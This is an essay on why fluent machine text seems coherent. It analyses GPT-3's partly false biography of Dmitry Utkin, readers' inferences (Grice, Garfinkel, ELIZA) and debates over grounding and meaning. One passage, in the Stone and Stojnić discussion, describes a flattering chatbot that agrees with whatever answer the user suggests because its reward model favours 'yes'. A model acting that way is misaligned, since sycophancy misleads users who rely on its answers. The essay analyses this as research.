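# Perceived coherence in machine-generated text, and the risks of language systems that are more fluent than grounded

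## What fluency, coherence and grounding mean

A language model is a computer system that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further on human ratings or on tasks with checkable answers. Such systems write letters, summaries, translations and answers to questions, and their prose is nearly always grammatical and easy to follow. When a person writes this way, readers tend to take it as a sign that the writer knows the subject. The question here is how far readers should infer the same of a machine whose text reads well. The terms need defining first, because "fluent", "coherent" and "grounded" come from different fields and people often use all three to mean little more than "good".

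### A biography of Dmitry Utkin

Terrorism researchers McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-3, then a new language model from OpenAI, with questions about extremist and armed groups. In a test about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, GPT-3 produced a series of questions and answers that included an eleven-sentence biography of the group's leader, Dmitry Utkin. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reprinted the biography in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as an example of machine text that stays coherent and on topic.

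In GPT-3's version, Utkin was born in 1971, lives in Moscow and has sat in the Russian parliament since 2016. He is a former officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. He commanded a special forces unit called Vostok, which fought separatists in Chechnya from 1994 to 1996, then advised Ramzan Kadyrov, the head of Chechnya, and became his deputy. He led one battalion in Chechnya in 2004–2005 and another in Georgia's breakaway regions in 2008–2009. Since 2014 he has led troops in eastern Ukraine, and he often travels to Syria.

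Much of the outline is right. Bellingcat's *Putin Chef's Kisses of Death* (2020), an open-source investigation published a month before the GPT-3 paper, describes Utkin as a career officer who fought in both Chechen wars, served in the GRU and later was a field commander in eastern Ukraine. A later RFE/RL profile, *The Man Called 'Wagner'*, places him and his fighters in Syria from 2015. Calling him the leader is defensible, though Bellingcat concluded from intercepted calls that he took orders from Russian officers and from a superior inside Wagner.

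The details are less accurate. Both outlets put his birth in 1970, as did the Council of the European Union (2021) when it sanctioned him. In a CV that Bellingcat traced to him, archived in January 2014, Utkin gave his home as Pskov, in north-western Russia, and the Council also had a Pskov address for him. Nobody named Utkin sat in the State Duma (the lower house of Russia's parliament) elected in 2016.

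GPT-3's sentences about Chechnya name a real unit and a real leader but conflict with their histories. Vostok was a GRU unit that served there, but it did not exist before the end of 1999. Its commanders came from the Yamadayev family, and the core of its men had fought against Russia in 1994–1996. Kadyrov became head of Chechnya only in 2007, but the order of GPT-3's sentences implies that Utkin was advising him before 2004. According to Bellingcat, Utkin served with a GRU brigade at Pechory, near the Estonian border, for about ten years from the early 2000s. The claim about the Georgian battalion lacks support, but Utkin's CV does not disprove it because he left a gap after 2008.

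The wording doesn't distinguish the true sentences from the false ones. Both kinds include dates, places and posts, and the career is in chronological order from the fighting of 1994–1996 onward. McGuffie and Newhouse, who knew the field, described the dialogue as "generally correct information". That is fair to the dialogue as a whole, which includes a figure of about 2,500 Wagner fighters in Syria, close to the number a former Wagner officer gave, but it is too generous to the biography. The passage shows that a well-written paragraph can contain false claims. It doesn't show how often models err today, because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and current models are far more accurate.

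### From fluency to factual accuracy

*Fluency* is how grammatical, natural and easy to read a text is, whatever its content. The Utkin biography is fluent, and so are these three sentences: "The ferry leaves at nine. Copper conducts electricity. My aunt prefers the blue curtains." Each is faultless English, but they are unrelated. They lack *cohesion*, the visible links between sentences, such as pronouns, connectives and repeated words. In GPT-3's answer, "he", "the unit" and "after that" are links of this kind.

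A text can have links between its sentences and still make no sense, as in "The ferry leaves at nine. Nine is a square number. Square tables, however, seat fewer guests, so she repainted it." Each sentence after the first repeats a word from the one before, and the connectives stand where a reader expects them. But the passage lacks *coherence*, the property of a text whose parts fit together into one intelligible whole. A text can also be coherent without such links. "The road was icy. Anna is in hospital" contains no connective and no repeated noun, yet almost anyone will read it as the report of an accident.

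*Perceived coherence* is the coherence a reader finds in a text. It may depend on what the reader adds, and it also depends on what the reader knows. The Utkin biography, for example, seems to describe a steady military career to a reader who doesn't know the Chechen dates, but a reader who remembers when Kadyrov took office will notice that the timeline becomes inconsistent partway through.

A reader can judge fluency, cohesion and coherence from the text alone. To judge a translation or a summary, the reader also needs a second text to compare it with, and to judge whether a text is true, the reader needs to know the relevant facts.

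*Adequacy* is how fully a translation keeps the meaning of its source. Suppose a museum in Spain posts the notice "El museo cierra los lunes, salvo en agosto" ("The museum closes on Mondays, except in August"). The translation "The museum closes on Mondays" is fluent and coherent but not adequate, because it omits the exception, and a visitor who reads no Spanish has no way to notice the omission.

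*Faithfulness* means that the source supports everything in the output. "The museum closes on Mondays, except in August, when entry is free" is adequate because it keeps the whole meaning of the notice, but it is unfaithful because the notice contains nothing about prices.

*Factual accuracy* is agreement with the facts, and a faithful text can lack it. If the museum changed its hours last year and left the old notice on the door, a perfect translation of the notice is false. In a real case, the Council's sanctions entry lists Utkin as chief executive of Concord Management and Consulting, a catering company. Bellingcat had shown sixteen months earlier that the Dmitry Utkin who briefly held that post was another man, eighteen years younger, who had legally taken the name a month before his appointment. A faithful summary of the entry would therefore contain a false statement. A text can also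 be accurate without being faithful. If entry to the museum is free in August, the translator's addition is true, even though the notice does not support it.

Researchers use *hallucination* for fluent output that is false or that its source does not support. Published error rates may therefore measure different things, since one test may count departures from a document and another may count false statements about the world. GPT-3 had no document to translate or summarise when it produced the Utkin biography, so adequacy and faithfulness do not apply to the biography, and its errors are factual.

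### Three senses of grounding

Two people can disagree about whether machine text is "grounded" without disagreeing about anything else, because the word names three different relations.

*Referential grounding* is a connection between words and the things they are about. Someone who has repaired pumps can connect the word "pump" with pumps. *Communicative grounding* is how two parties establish that they understand each other, through nods, questions and corrections. Bender and colleagues mean this kind when they describe conversation as resting on common ground, the knowledge that both parties share and know they share. *Evidential grounding* is support for a statement in a source or other evidence. A company that advertises answers "grounded in your documents" is promising only evidential grounding.

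An engineer standing in front of a pump says "The left pump is leaking" into a radio that has gone dead. Her words have referential grounding, because she is looking at the pump she means, and evidential grounding, because there is water on the floor. They have no communicative grounding, because nobody heard her and nobody has settled whether "left" means left from the door or left from the tank.

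Now suppose she records the fault in the maintenance log, and a colleague asks a text-only language model to summarize the log. The model produces the same sentence. This time the sentence has evidential grounding in the log. Whether it has referential grounding for the model is disputed, because the model has never had any contact with a pump. Bender and colleagues argue that it has none, because training text supplies only the form of language and not its meaning.

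One sentence in the Utkin biography begins "According to open sources" and places him in Moscow. A reader can connect the name with a man and "Moscow" with a city, so the words have referential grounding for the reader. But GPT-3 named no source, and as McGuffie and Newhouse used it, the system could not look one up. Human writers use the phrase "According to open sources" when they have evidence, but GPT-3 produced it without any.

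### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text, building an answer one token at a time. The probability of a text w₁, w₂, …, w_T is the product, over every position t, of P(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}), the probability of each token given all those before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers used in the calculation, so that the tokens that actually come next in a large body of writing receive higher probabilities. Bender and colleagues report that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and a training set of 570 gigabytes. One reason a model can write well and still be wrong is that this procedure favours likely continuations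 and has no step that checks a fact, such as a birth year, against a record.

How long a text stays coherent depends on how much of it the model can use at each step. Older n-gram models predicted each word from a fixed number of preceding words, usually five or fewer (with five, the formula is P(w_t | w_{t−5}, …, w_{t−1})). If such a model were partway through the Utkin biography, at the words "adviser to the head of", it could continue with "Chechnya" or "marketing", because it could no longer use the earlier mentions of Utkin and Wagner or the original question. Each short stretch would read well, but the paragraph would drift off topic. Engineers mostly used n-gram models to choose among the candidate outputs of a speech recogniser or a translation system, where a short range could still be useful. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, has a far longer range.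 At each step it weighs the earlier tokens in its window and draws most on those that its training has made relevant, so a name from the first sentence can still influence the tenth. McGuffie and Newhouse found that GPT-3's window was too small for a forum thread that had run for years, but later models have much larger windows. A larger window helps a model keep a biography consistent with its own earlier sentences, even though those sentences may be wrong.

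GPT-3 in 2020 had only this first stage of training. Most models that people now use were trained further on selected instructions and human preferences, which changes their style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this later training. Both versions continued the same human-written openings, taken from news, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and scientific abstracts, at similar lengths. Pangram, the most accurate of the AI-text detectors they tried, flagged 98.5% of the continuations from the further-trained models and 9.2% of those from the originals. Anand and colleagues describe the resulting style as polished, hedged and highly regular.

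A detector of this kind picks up style, and the comparison did not measure whether the polished text was more often true. It may be, since later training can also reward correct answers, so someone choosing between two systems could reasonably treat better writing as weak evidence of a better system. Good writing is much weaker evidence about which sentences within a single answer are true, because a style that comes from training is likely to appear in a model's true and false sentences alike. Even without the later training, GPT-3 wrote that Utkin was in parliament as fluently as it wrote that he was in the GRU.

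## How readers make sense of text, whoever or whatever wrote it

The Utkin biography reads as the story of one career partly because readers connect its sentences. GPT-3 put his post with Kadyrov after his command in Chechnya, and a reader is likely to infer that the command led to the post. Linguists, psychologists and sociologists studied this habit long before language models existed. Most used short texts written by people, but one experiment used replies taken from a table of random numbers.

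### The unstated cause

A reader who sees "The road was icy. Anna is in hospital" and expects neighbouring sentences to be related looks for a link between the ice and the hospital. The reader finds one in general knowledge, since cars skid on ice, skids injure people, and hospitals treat the injured. The reader also has to assume that Anna was on that road, that she was hurt there, and that the ice came first. The text states none of this, and both sentences could be true without an accident, for example if Anna went in for a planned operation on a day when the road happened to be icy.

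In *Coherence and Coreference*, Jerry Hobbs (1979) called links of this kind coherence relations and argued that readers actively look for them. In his best-known example, a man takes a train from Paris to Istanbul. Readers don't pause if the next sentence says he has family there, but they do if it says he likes spinach. Some start to wonder whether Istanbul is famous for its spinach, which suggests that they expect the two sentences to be linked.

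Andrew Kehler (2002), in *Coherence, Reference, and the Theory of Grammar*, stated the conditions more exactly. If the first sentence asserts P and the second asserts Q, the relation is Result when the reader can accept that P normally leads to Q ("The road was icy. Anna is in hospital"). It is Explanation when Q normally leads to P, as in the same pair reversed ("Anna is in hospital. The road was icy"). In "The road was icy, but Anna got home safely", the relation is Violated Expectation, because P would normally lead to the opposite of Q. Besides these causal relations, Kehler described two other families, one based on resemblance and one on events that follow each other in time. Recognizing a causal relation depends on the reader's knowledge of what normally leads to what, so two readers who know different things about the world can disagree about whether a text is coherent.

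*Cohesion in English* (Halliday and Hasan, 1976) examines how the words of a text connect its sentences. In one example, a recipe tells the cook to wash and core six cooking apples, then in the next sentence to put them into a fireproof dish. The word "them" ties the two sentences together. The book distinguishes five kinds of tie: reference (pronouns, for instance), substitution, ellipsis, conjunction, and the repetition or association of vocabulary. An analyst can mark and count these ties on a page, but can't do the same with events that the text leaves unstated.

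Readers often need to know the coherence relation between two sentences before they can interpret a cohesive tie such as a pronoun. Hobbs gave the example "John can open Bill's safe. He knows the combination." Here "he" is John, because knowing the combination explains being able to open the safe. If the second sentence were "He should change the combination", "he" would be Bill. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers use their knowledge of safes to work out who "he" is.

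### Bridges and titles

Susan Haviland and Herbert Clark (1974), in *What's New?*, timed some of the work readers do to connect sentences. People read pairs of sentences and pressed a button when they had understood the second, which might be "The beer was warm". The phrase "the beer" implies that the reader already knows which beer is meant, as they would after reading "We got some beer out of the trunk". If the first sentence was instead "We checked the picnic supplies", the reader had to infer that the supplies included beer. Psychologists call this a bridging inference, and it slowed people down by more than a tenth of a second.

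Haviland and Clark tested whether the faster pairs were read faster because they repeated the word "beer". They tried "Andrew was especially fond of beer", which contains the word but doesn't refer to any particular beer, and readers were slow again. The repeated word, a cohesive tie in Halliday and Hasan's sense, therefore did not spare readers the inference. Readers seldom feel that they have added anything, perhaps because a delay this short is hard to notice.

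Readers can add much more than this. In *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding*, John Bransford and Marcia Johnson (1972) played people a paragraph about a procedure that involves arranging things into groups, going somewhere else if the facilities are lacking, and not doing too many things at once. Every sentence is ordinary English, and the connectives are in their usual places. One group learned beforehand that the paragraph was about washing clothes, another learned it only afterwards, and a third never learned it. All three groups rated their understanding on a seven-point scale and wrote down what they remembered of the paragraph's eighteen ideas.

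Listeners in Bransford and Johnson's study who were told the topic first gave an average rating of 4.5 and recalled 5.8 ideas. Those who were never told it gave 2.3 and recalled 2.8. Learning the topic afterwards did not help (2.1 and 2.7), so listeners must have used it sentence by sentence to decide what words like "things" and "facilities" meant. Bransford and Johnson wrote the paragraph to be vague, so we can't infer how large the effect would be in ordinary prose. Still, someone who asks a language model a question is in much the same position as the first group. They know the topic before they read the answer, and can use it to give a general sentence a definite meaning.

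### Grice and the helpful stranger

Readers also reason about the person behind the words. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) proposed that people in conversation assume a cooperative principle, which is that each person contributes what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He spelled this out in maxims of quantity (give as much information as is needed, and no more), quality (do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). Hearers use these assumptions to work out implicatures, which are things a speaker conveys without saying them.

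In one of Grice's examples, a motorist standing by a car says he has run out of petrol, and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The motorist understands that the garage is open and sells petrol, though the passer-by has said neither.

1. The passer-by has said only that there is a garage round the corner.
2. Nothing suggests that the passer-by has stopped cooperating, so the remark should be relevant to the need for petrol.
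3. It would not be relevant if the passer-by thought that the garage was shut or had no petrol.
4. So the passer-by must think that the garage is open, or at least may be, and has petrol to sell.
5. The passer-by knows that the motorist can work this out, and has done nothing to prevent it.
6. So the passer-by intends the motorist to believe it, or is content to let him.

Only the first step is about words, while the other five are about what the passer-by thinks, knows and wants. If a motorist types the same problem into a language model and gets the same sentence back, he will probably draw the same conclusion just as fast. Whether a model has beliefs or intentions that could support steps 2 to 6 is disputed. The motorist could reach the conclusion without assuming that it does, because people who direct stranded motorists to a garage usually have an open one in mind, and a model trained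 on their writing will tend to name garages in similar circumstances. But that is a generalisation about past texts, and it gives him no assurance that anyone has considered whether this garage is open tonight.

### Garfinkel's counsellor

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel tested what happens when replies carry no intention. *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (2019), written for a 1959 congress and published in full sixty years later, describes the experiment. Garfinkel told ten undergraduates that a psychiatry department was exploring alternatives to psychotherapy. Each student described a personal problem over an intercom to a "counsellor" in the next room, then asked ten or more yes-or-no questions. After every reply, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded a comment on tape. The counsellor was an experimenter who read the replies from a list prepared in advance using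 a table of random numbers.

Garfinkel printed two of the transcripts. In one, a Jewish student asks about dating a gentile girl when his father seems to disapprove. In the other, a physics student with poor grades asks about changing his major. Although their problems were unrelated, both students received the same first nine replies (no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no) and took them as advice.

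In the third reply, the counsellor told the first student to keep seeing the girl even if his father only pretended to approve. The student had expected a no, and decided that the counsellor did not know his father well enough. Later he asked whether he and a future wife should tell their children about the religious difference or bring them up to believe there had never been one. The counsellor answered no, which did not choose between the two options, but the student agreed and added that the children should be told. The physics student got a yes when he asked whether he could improve his study habits and, five questions later, a no when he asked whether he could develop good enough ones. He accepted the no, then asked whether he should quit school and got a yes.

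All ten got through the exchange without difficulty and could report the advice they had received. When a reply puzzled them, they waited for later ones to clear it up, or supposed that the adviser had learned more in the meantime or changed his mind. They also attributed the content of their own questions to him. The physics student asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study, was told "no", and commented, "He says I shouldn't come to school and study."

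Garfinkel concluded that the students were using the documentary method of interpretation, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person treats each remark as evidence of an underlying pattern, in this case a counsellor's considered view, and uses the supposed pattern to decide what each remark means. Because the remarks and the pattern support each other, people can make a great many replies fit. Some students suspected a trick, but they then took the replies as evidence of deceit and found it very hard to grasp that the replies had no connection with their questions. Their suspicion faded when a reply made good sense, especially if it agreed with what they already thought.

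This is limited evidence about people in general. Garfinkel presented it as a demonstration and designed it to exaggerate the method he wanted to study. There were ten students and no comparison group with a real counsellor, and he didn't report how many students became suspicious. The cover story gave them good reason to expect sensible answers. A bare yes or no is also unlikely to clash with a question, because the student supplies all the content, whereas a full sentence can be plainly irrelevant. In *Machine Down* (2023), a study of Garfinkel's archive, Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues trace his yes-or-no experiments back to 1946 and report that participants were often more satisfied with random answers. The 1959 paper contains no comparison that could test this, but it does establish that people can feel well advised after receiving random answers.

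### ELIZA

A few years later, Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program he had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that replied to typed remarks in whole sentences. Its behaviour depended on a script, a list of words and rules that anyone could rewrite. The best-known script, DOCTOR, made it respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's remarks back as questions.

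Weizenbaum worked through the input "You are very helpful". The program reads the line from left to right and looks up each word in its list of keywords. It finds "you" and replaces it with "I", which gives "I are very helpful". Each keyword has decomposition rules, patterns for cutting a sentence into numbered parts, which the program tries in order. The first pattern for "you" requires the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The second is (0 I are 0), where 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It matches and cuts the line into an empty part, "I", "are" and "very helpful".

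The program then applies the first reassembly rule attached to that pattern, (What makes you think I am 4). It replaces the 4 with the fourth part and types "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time the pattern matches, it uses the next rule, so its replies vary. When a line has no keyword, the program types a remark such as "Please go on", or brings back something the user typed earlier about "my" mother or "my" job. The procedure would work the same way if "helpful" were a nonsense word.

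Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist can act as if he knew almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. This assumption is the second step of Grice's derivation. Weizenbaum saw that users also credited their partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, and he called all this "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

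Weizenbaum's evidence about users is thin. In his 1966 paper, he wrote that some had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no number and described no test. He proposed experiments in which researchers would make the program gradually worse to find the point where people stopped believing in it, but he reported no results. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, he later recalled that when his secretary first tried the program, she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. In a 1976 book, he wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Stories like these led to the term *ELIZA effect*, the tendency to attribute more understanding to a program than it has.

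No one knows how many people ELIZA fooled. A person may want to be alone while typing about her troubles and still know that she is typing to a machine, and Eisenmann and colleagues suggest that the privacy a machine offered may have been part of the appeal. In *The Second Self* (1984), the sociologist Sherry Turkle described some users who tried to expose the program and many more who avoided questions they knew would confuse it. People who avoid such questions have a fair idea of what they are dealing with. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies digital media, has argued that long sessions with ELIZA usually turn into play. The program's purpose is also easy to mistake. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret each other and machines, and did not set out to invent a chatbot.

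Garfinkel worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968. In a recorded discussion that Eisenmann and colleagues transcribe, he compares the program to one of two violinists, because it supplies half of each exchange and nobody can tell what it is doing until the other player comes in. On this view, users were doing the work that any conversation requires, and were not deluded. This is a fair account of how an exchange comes to make sense, but it does not settle whether a user's beliefs about the program are true. A user can rightly find "What makes you think I am very helpful" a reasonable question, but would be mistaken to think that ELIZA, whose rules are open to inspection, wants to know the answer.

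### When readers stop making allowances

Readers find some texts incoherent. Bransford and Johnson's listeners who lacked the topic gave low ratings because they could tell that they were not following. Readers also check new sentences against earlier ones. In *Updating a Mental Model*, Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien (1993) gave people a story in which a woman called Mary orders a cheeseburger. People read that sentence more slowly if the story had introduced her, several sentences earlier, as a strict vegetarian.

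This checking is far from complete. In *The Illusion of Knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) asked students to look for contradictions in short expository texts. The students often missed them, even when the contradictory sentences were adjacent, and rated their understanding as high.

In conversation, people make allowances for odd replies for a while. Weizenbaum thought that such a reply could even improve a user's opinion of the partner, because the user would invent a more elaborate reason for it. The opinion collapses when these reasons become too many or begin to contradict each other. In 1969 Garfinkel set out to cause this kind of trouble with LYRIC, a teaching program for which he and a student had written conversational scripts. In a transcript that Eisenmann and colleagues reproduce, he types little except "uh", a few remarks about needing time to think, and long rows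 of dots. LYRIC replies that it understands perfectly, asks "What do you think about it?" twice in a row, and finally announces that the machine is down. A patient user might take the first "What do you think about it?" as a real question, but the second comes in reply to a request for another minute and is much harder to explain.

Repetition also revealed that some later systems were machines. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) found that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, repeated the same phrases in loops when the program running it searched for the most probable continuation. Choosing the next token at random from the likelier ones largely prevented this. Current models seldom loop, and they can use far more of the earlier conversation than ELIZA could, so their users see fewer of the cues that made ELIZA's users reconsider.

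## Is the coherence of machine text only in the reader?

Garfinkel's students and ELIZA's users supplied much of the sense they found in the replies. Bender and colleagues argue that readers of a modern language model's output do the same, however good the writing becomes. They call GPT-3's biography of Utkin only "seemingly" coherent because, in their view, coherence is in the eye of the beholder. Their argument has five steps.

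1. People understand language by working out what a speaker believes and intends, in light of the common ground they have with that speaker.
2. They do this even when the author is absent or unknown, by forming a partial picture of who wrote the text and what that person shares with them.
3. A language model has no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.
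4. If one side of an exchange means nothing, the meaning that the other side finds is an illusion.
5. So the meaning that readers find in a language model's output is an illusion.

Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) because, in their view, it joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean.

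The claims about readers have good support. Grice's motorist reasons about what the passer-by thinks and wants, and Garfinkel's students inferred a thoughtful counsellor from random answers. But people can also understand a sentence without picturing anyone behind it. A passenger who reads on a station display that the 9.40 is late doesn't ask what the display's programmers believe. Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss such signs in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. The usual explanation of their meaning is that engineers designed the system to put particular data into words. A chatbot generally has no fixed data to report, and no engineer decided what each of its sentences should convey, so if its output means something, there has to be another reason.

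Coherence depends partly on the text, so "in the eye of the beholder" is too strong if it implies that only the reader matters. A reader who finds the Utkin biography coherent would soon be unable to follow a paragraph from an n-gram model, and since the reader is the same, the difference must come from the text. Stone and Stojnić also find explanations, contrasts and elaborations in ChatGPT's replies, the same relations that Kehler described in human writing. Bender and colleagues could accept all of this, since they too contrast GPT-3 with n-gram models. They claim that a text can have this structure without meaning anything.

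### The octopus

Much of the case that a model has no communicative intent comes from an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. NLU stands for natural language understanding. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between expressions E and communicative intents I. It contains each pair (e, i) for which a speaker can use e to convey i. When someone says "Open the window!", i is the wish that a particular listener should open a particular window. Understanding e means recovering i. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, helps listeners do this by pairing an expression with its conventional meaning s, the part that stays constant across uses. Because both relations connect language to things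 outside it, a system trained only on members of E has, on this account, nothing from which to learn either one.

Their illustration is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is good at finding statistical patterns. In time, O can predict how B will respond to A, and notices which words occur in similar contexts. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

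O handles small talk well, because B's old messages are a good guide to what B would say about an ordinary evening. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks B for comments. O doesn't know what rope or coconuts are, but B used to answer similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well accept it as a sensible reply, but Bender and Koller say this is only because A supplies all of its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what A means and cannot help. O would fail the test at this point if A survived long enough to notice the deception.

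In a second example, a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without a compiler or any record of what the programs do when they run, and is then asked to execute one. In a third, a system learns from English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair, but the examples are meant to show what the training data leave out.

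Bender and Koller use the octopus story to make a claim about meaning and to predict that a system with access only to form will break down when someone needs help with a new situation. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible answers to questions like this, partly because their training text includes what a great many people have written about bears, sticks and weapons, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people chatting. Bender and Koller had argued that more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But that follows only if the octopus cannot generalise from old messages to new ones, which current models can do.

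The claim about meaning is harder to dismiss, because good advice about sticks doesn't show that a system could pick out a stick. Bender defended it again in a 2023 essay, *Thought Experiment in the National Library of Thailand*. In the essay, someone who knows no Thai has unlimited time in the library, which has been stripped of all books except those written only in Thai and without pictures. Bender asked whether this person could learn to understand written Thai. Readers suggested looking for a translation of a book they already knew well. Bender answered that this brings in knowledge from outside the Thai text, which the octopus lacks.

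### What models learn from besides text

Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They accepted that a system could learn some meaning if its training also included photographs, records of interaction or labels showing how two texts are related. In response to an objection about Java, they noted that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. They agreed that a system could learn something about the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They called this partial grounding.

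Most current models learn from more than that. Many are trained on images, and later training on ratings and checkable tasks provides further information. In a programming task, software runs the model's code and uses the result to adjust the model's parameters. This supplies the link between programs and their behaviour that was missing from the Java example. So by Bender and Koller's own standard, the octopus poorly represents the systems people now use.

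Language models have written mathematical proofs that pass a proof checker, a program that verifies each step against formal rules. This is strong evidence that the proofs are correct. But the program checks only a proof's form and would accept the same proof from any author, so passing the check doesn't settle whether the symbols refer to anything for the model.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) concludes that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient to connect a system's internal states to the world. It describes an imaginary implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a network that developers train on millions of these recordings to predict what comes next. The network would connect the word "coconut" with the look and weight of coconuts, which the octopus could not do, but its training would still consist of predicting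 recordings of other people's lives.

Stone and Stojnić do largely agree with Bender that language models lack communicative intent. After learning to predict text, a chatbot is typically optimised against a reward model, a second network that estimates how highly people would rate an answer. The reward model scores wordings, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour any particular proposition. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P." A flattering chatbot might answer "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right, because it consistently favours the word "yes", whatever follows. Stone and Stojnić think that retrieved documents, tools and step-by-step reasoning restrict what a model writes without giving it an intention to communicate. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that ChatGPT does have beliefs and desires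 and is a full linguistic agent. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what its communicative intentions would consist of.

### Maps, colours and rhymes

Researchers can test for a model of the world more directly by examining the inside of a network. For example, they can train a simple program, called a probe, to read a quantity such as latitude from the numbers the network computes when it processes a city's name. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that when Liétard and colleagues tried this on several language models in 2021, the probes did better than chance at recovering the coordinates of cities and at telling which countries share a border, and that they did better with larger models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Gurnee and Tegmark for places and times in Meta's Llama-2 models.

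Patel and Pavlick, whose 2022 work Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe, tested behaviour instead. They gave GPT-3 examples that matched colour words with numerical codes for red, green and blue light, then asked for the codes of colours it had not been shown. GPT-3 did well, so its use of colour words must have reflected how the colours relate to each other. It also learned directions such as "left" and "north" in small worlds drawn with text characters, and could still apply them after the researchers rotated the worlds.

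A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested for use by altering a model's internal states while it worked. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, but Sacramento when the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. In another test, the model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

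These results count against the claim that a language model has no model of the world at all, at least if a model of the world is an internal structure that matches some part of the world and affects what the system does. They also make "parrot" a misleading word for a system that prepares a rhyme before it writes the line. But the results come from a few domains and particular models, so they don't show that a given answer draws on such a structure.

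They also do not show that the structure is about the world. Numbers that match the distances between ten cities could also match the distances between ten components on a circuit board. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such a match is not enough for reference, because matches are easy to find. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives the sceptic's version of the point, that the model acquired these structures by predicting text, not by acting in the world or taking part in social life. It also points out that the parrot argument depends on a theory of meaning that requires reference. On a rival theory, distributional semantics, a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, which a language model is very well placed to learn.

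### Peano and the ants

Someone can think that meaning requires reference without thinking that speakers must have encountered what they talk about. Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) begins with ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

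Luke's only belief about Peano comes from a mistaken sentence in a short article, and it is actually true of Gödel. He couldn't tell the two apart, but he still refers to Peano when he uses the name, because the name has a history that runs from Peano through other people's uses of it to the article. Externalism is the philosophical view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. In a similar example from Hilary Putnam, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm".

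If Luke can do this, a language model that has learned from the same article might do it too. In the octopus argument, training text is mere form. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the text comes with a history of use, which may fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to it. They don't claim to have proved that it does. They conclude that a lack of experience is the wrong reason for denying reference, and that the question is whether a model belongs to a community that uses the words. They leave open whether it does, and whether a model could have even the minimal, implicit intention to use words as others do.

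Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's internal states can be about things in the world because of how the model was trained. A state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it, which requires the state to have a function. Some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, because natural selection favoured them for doing so, and they misrepresent when they fire without an edge. Training a language model to predict the next token gives it a function that concerns only text. But when raters reward true answers, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, the model acquires a function that depends on how things are in the world. They do not claim that the model understands what its states are about.

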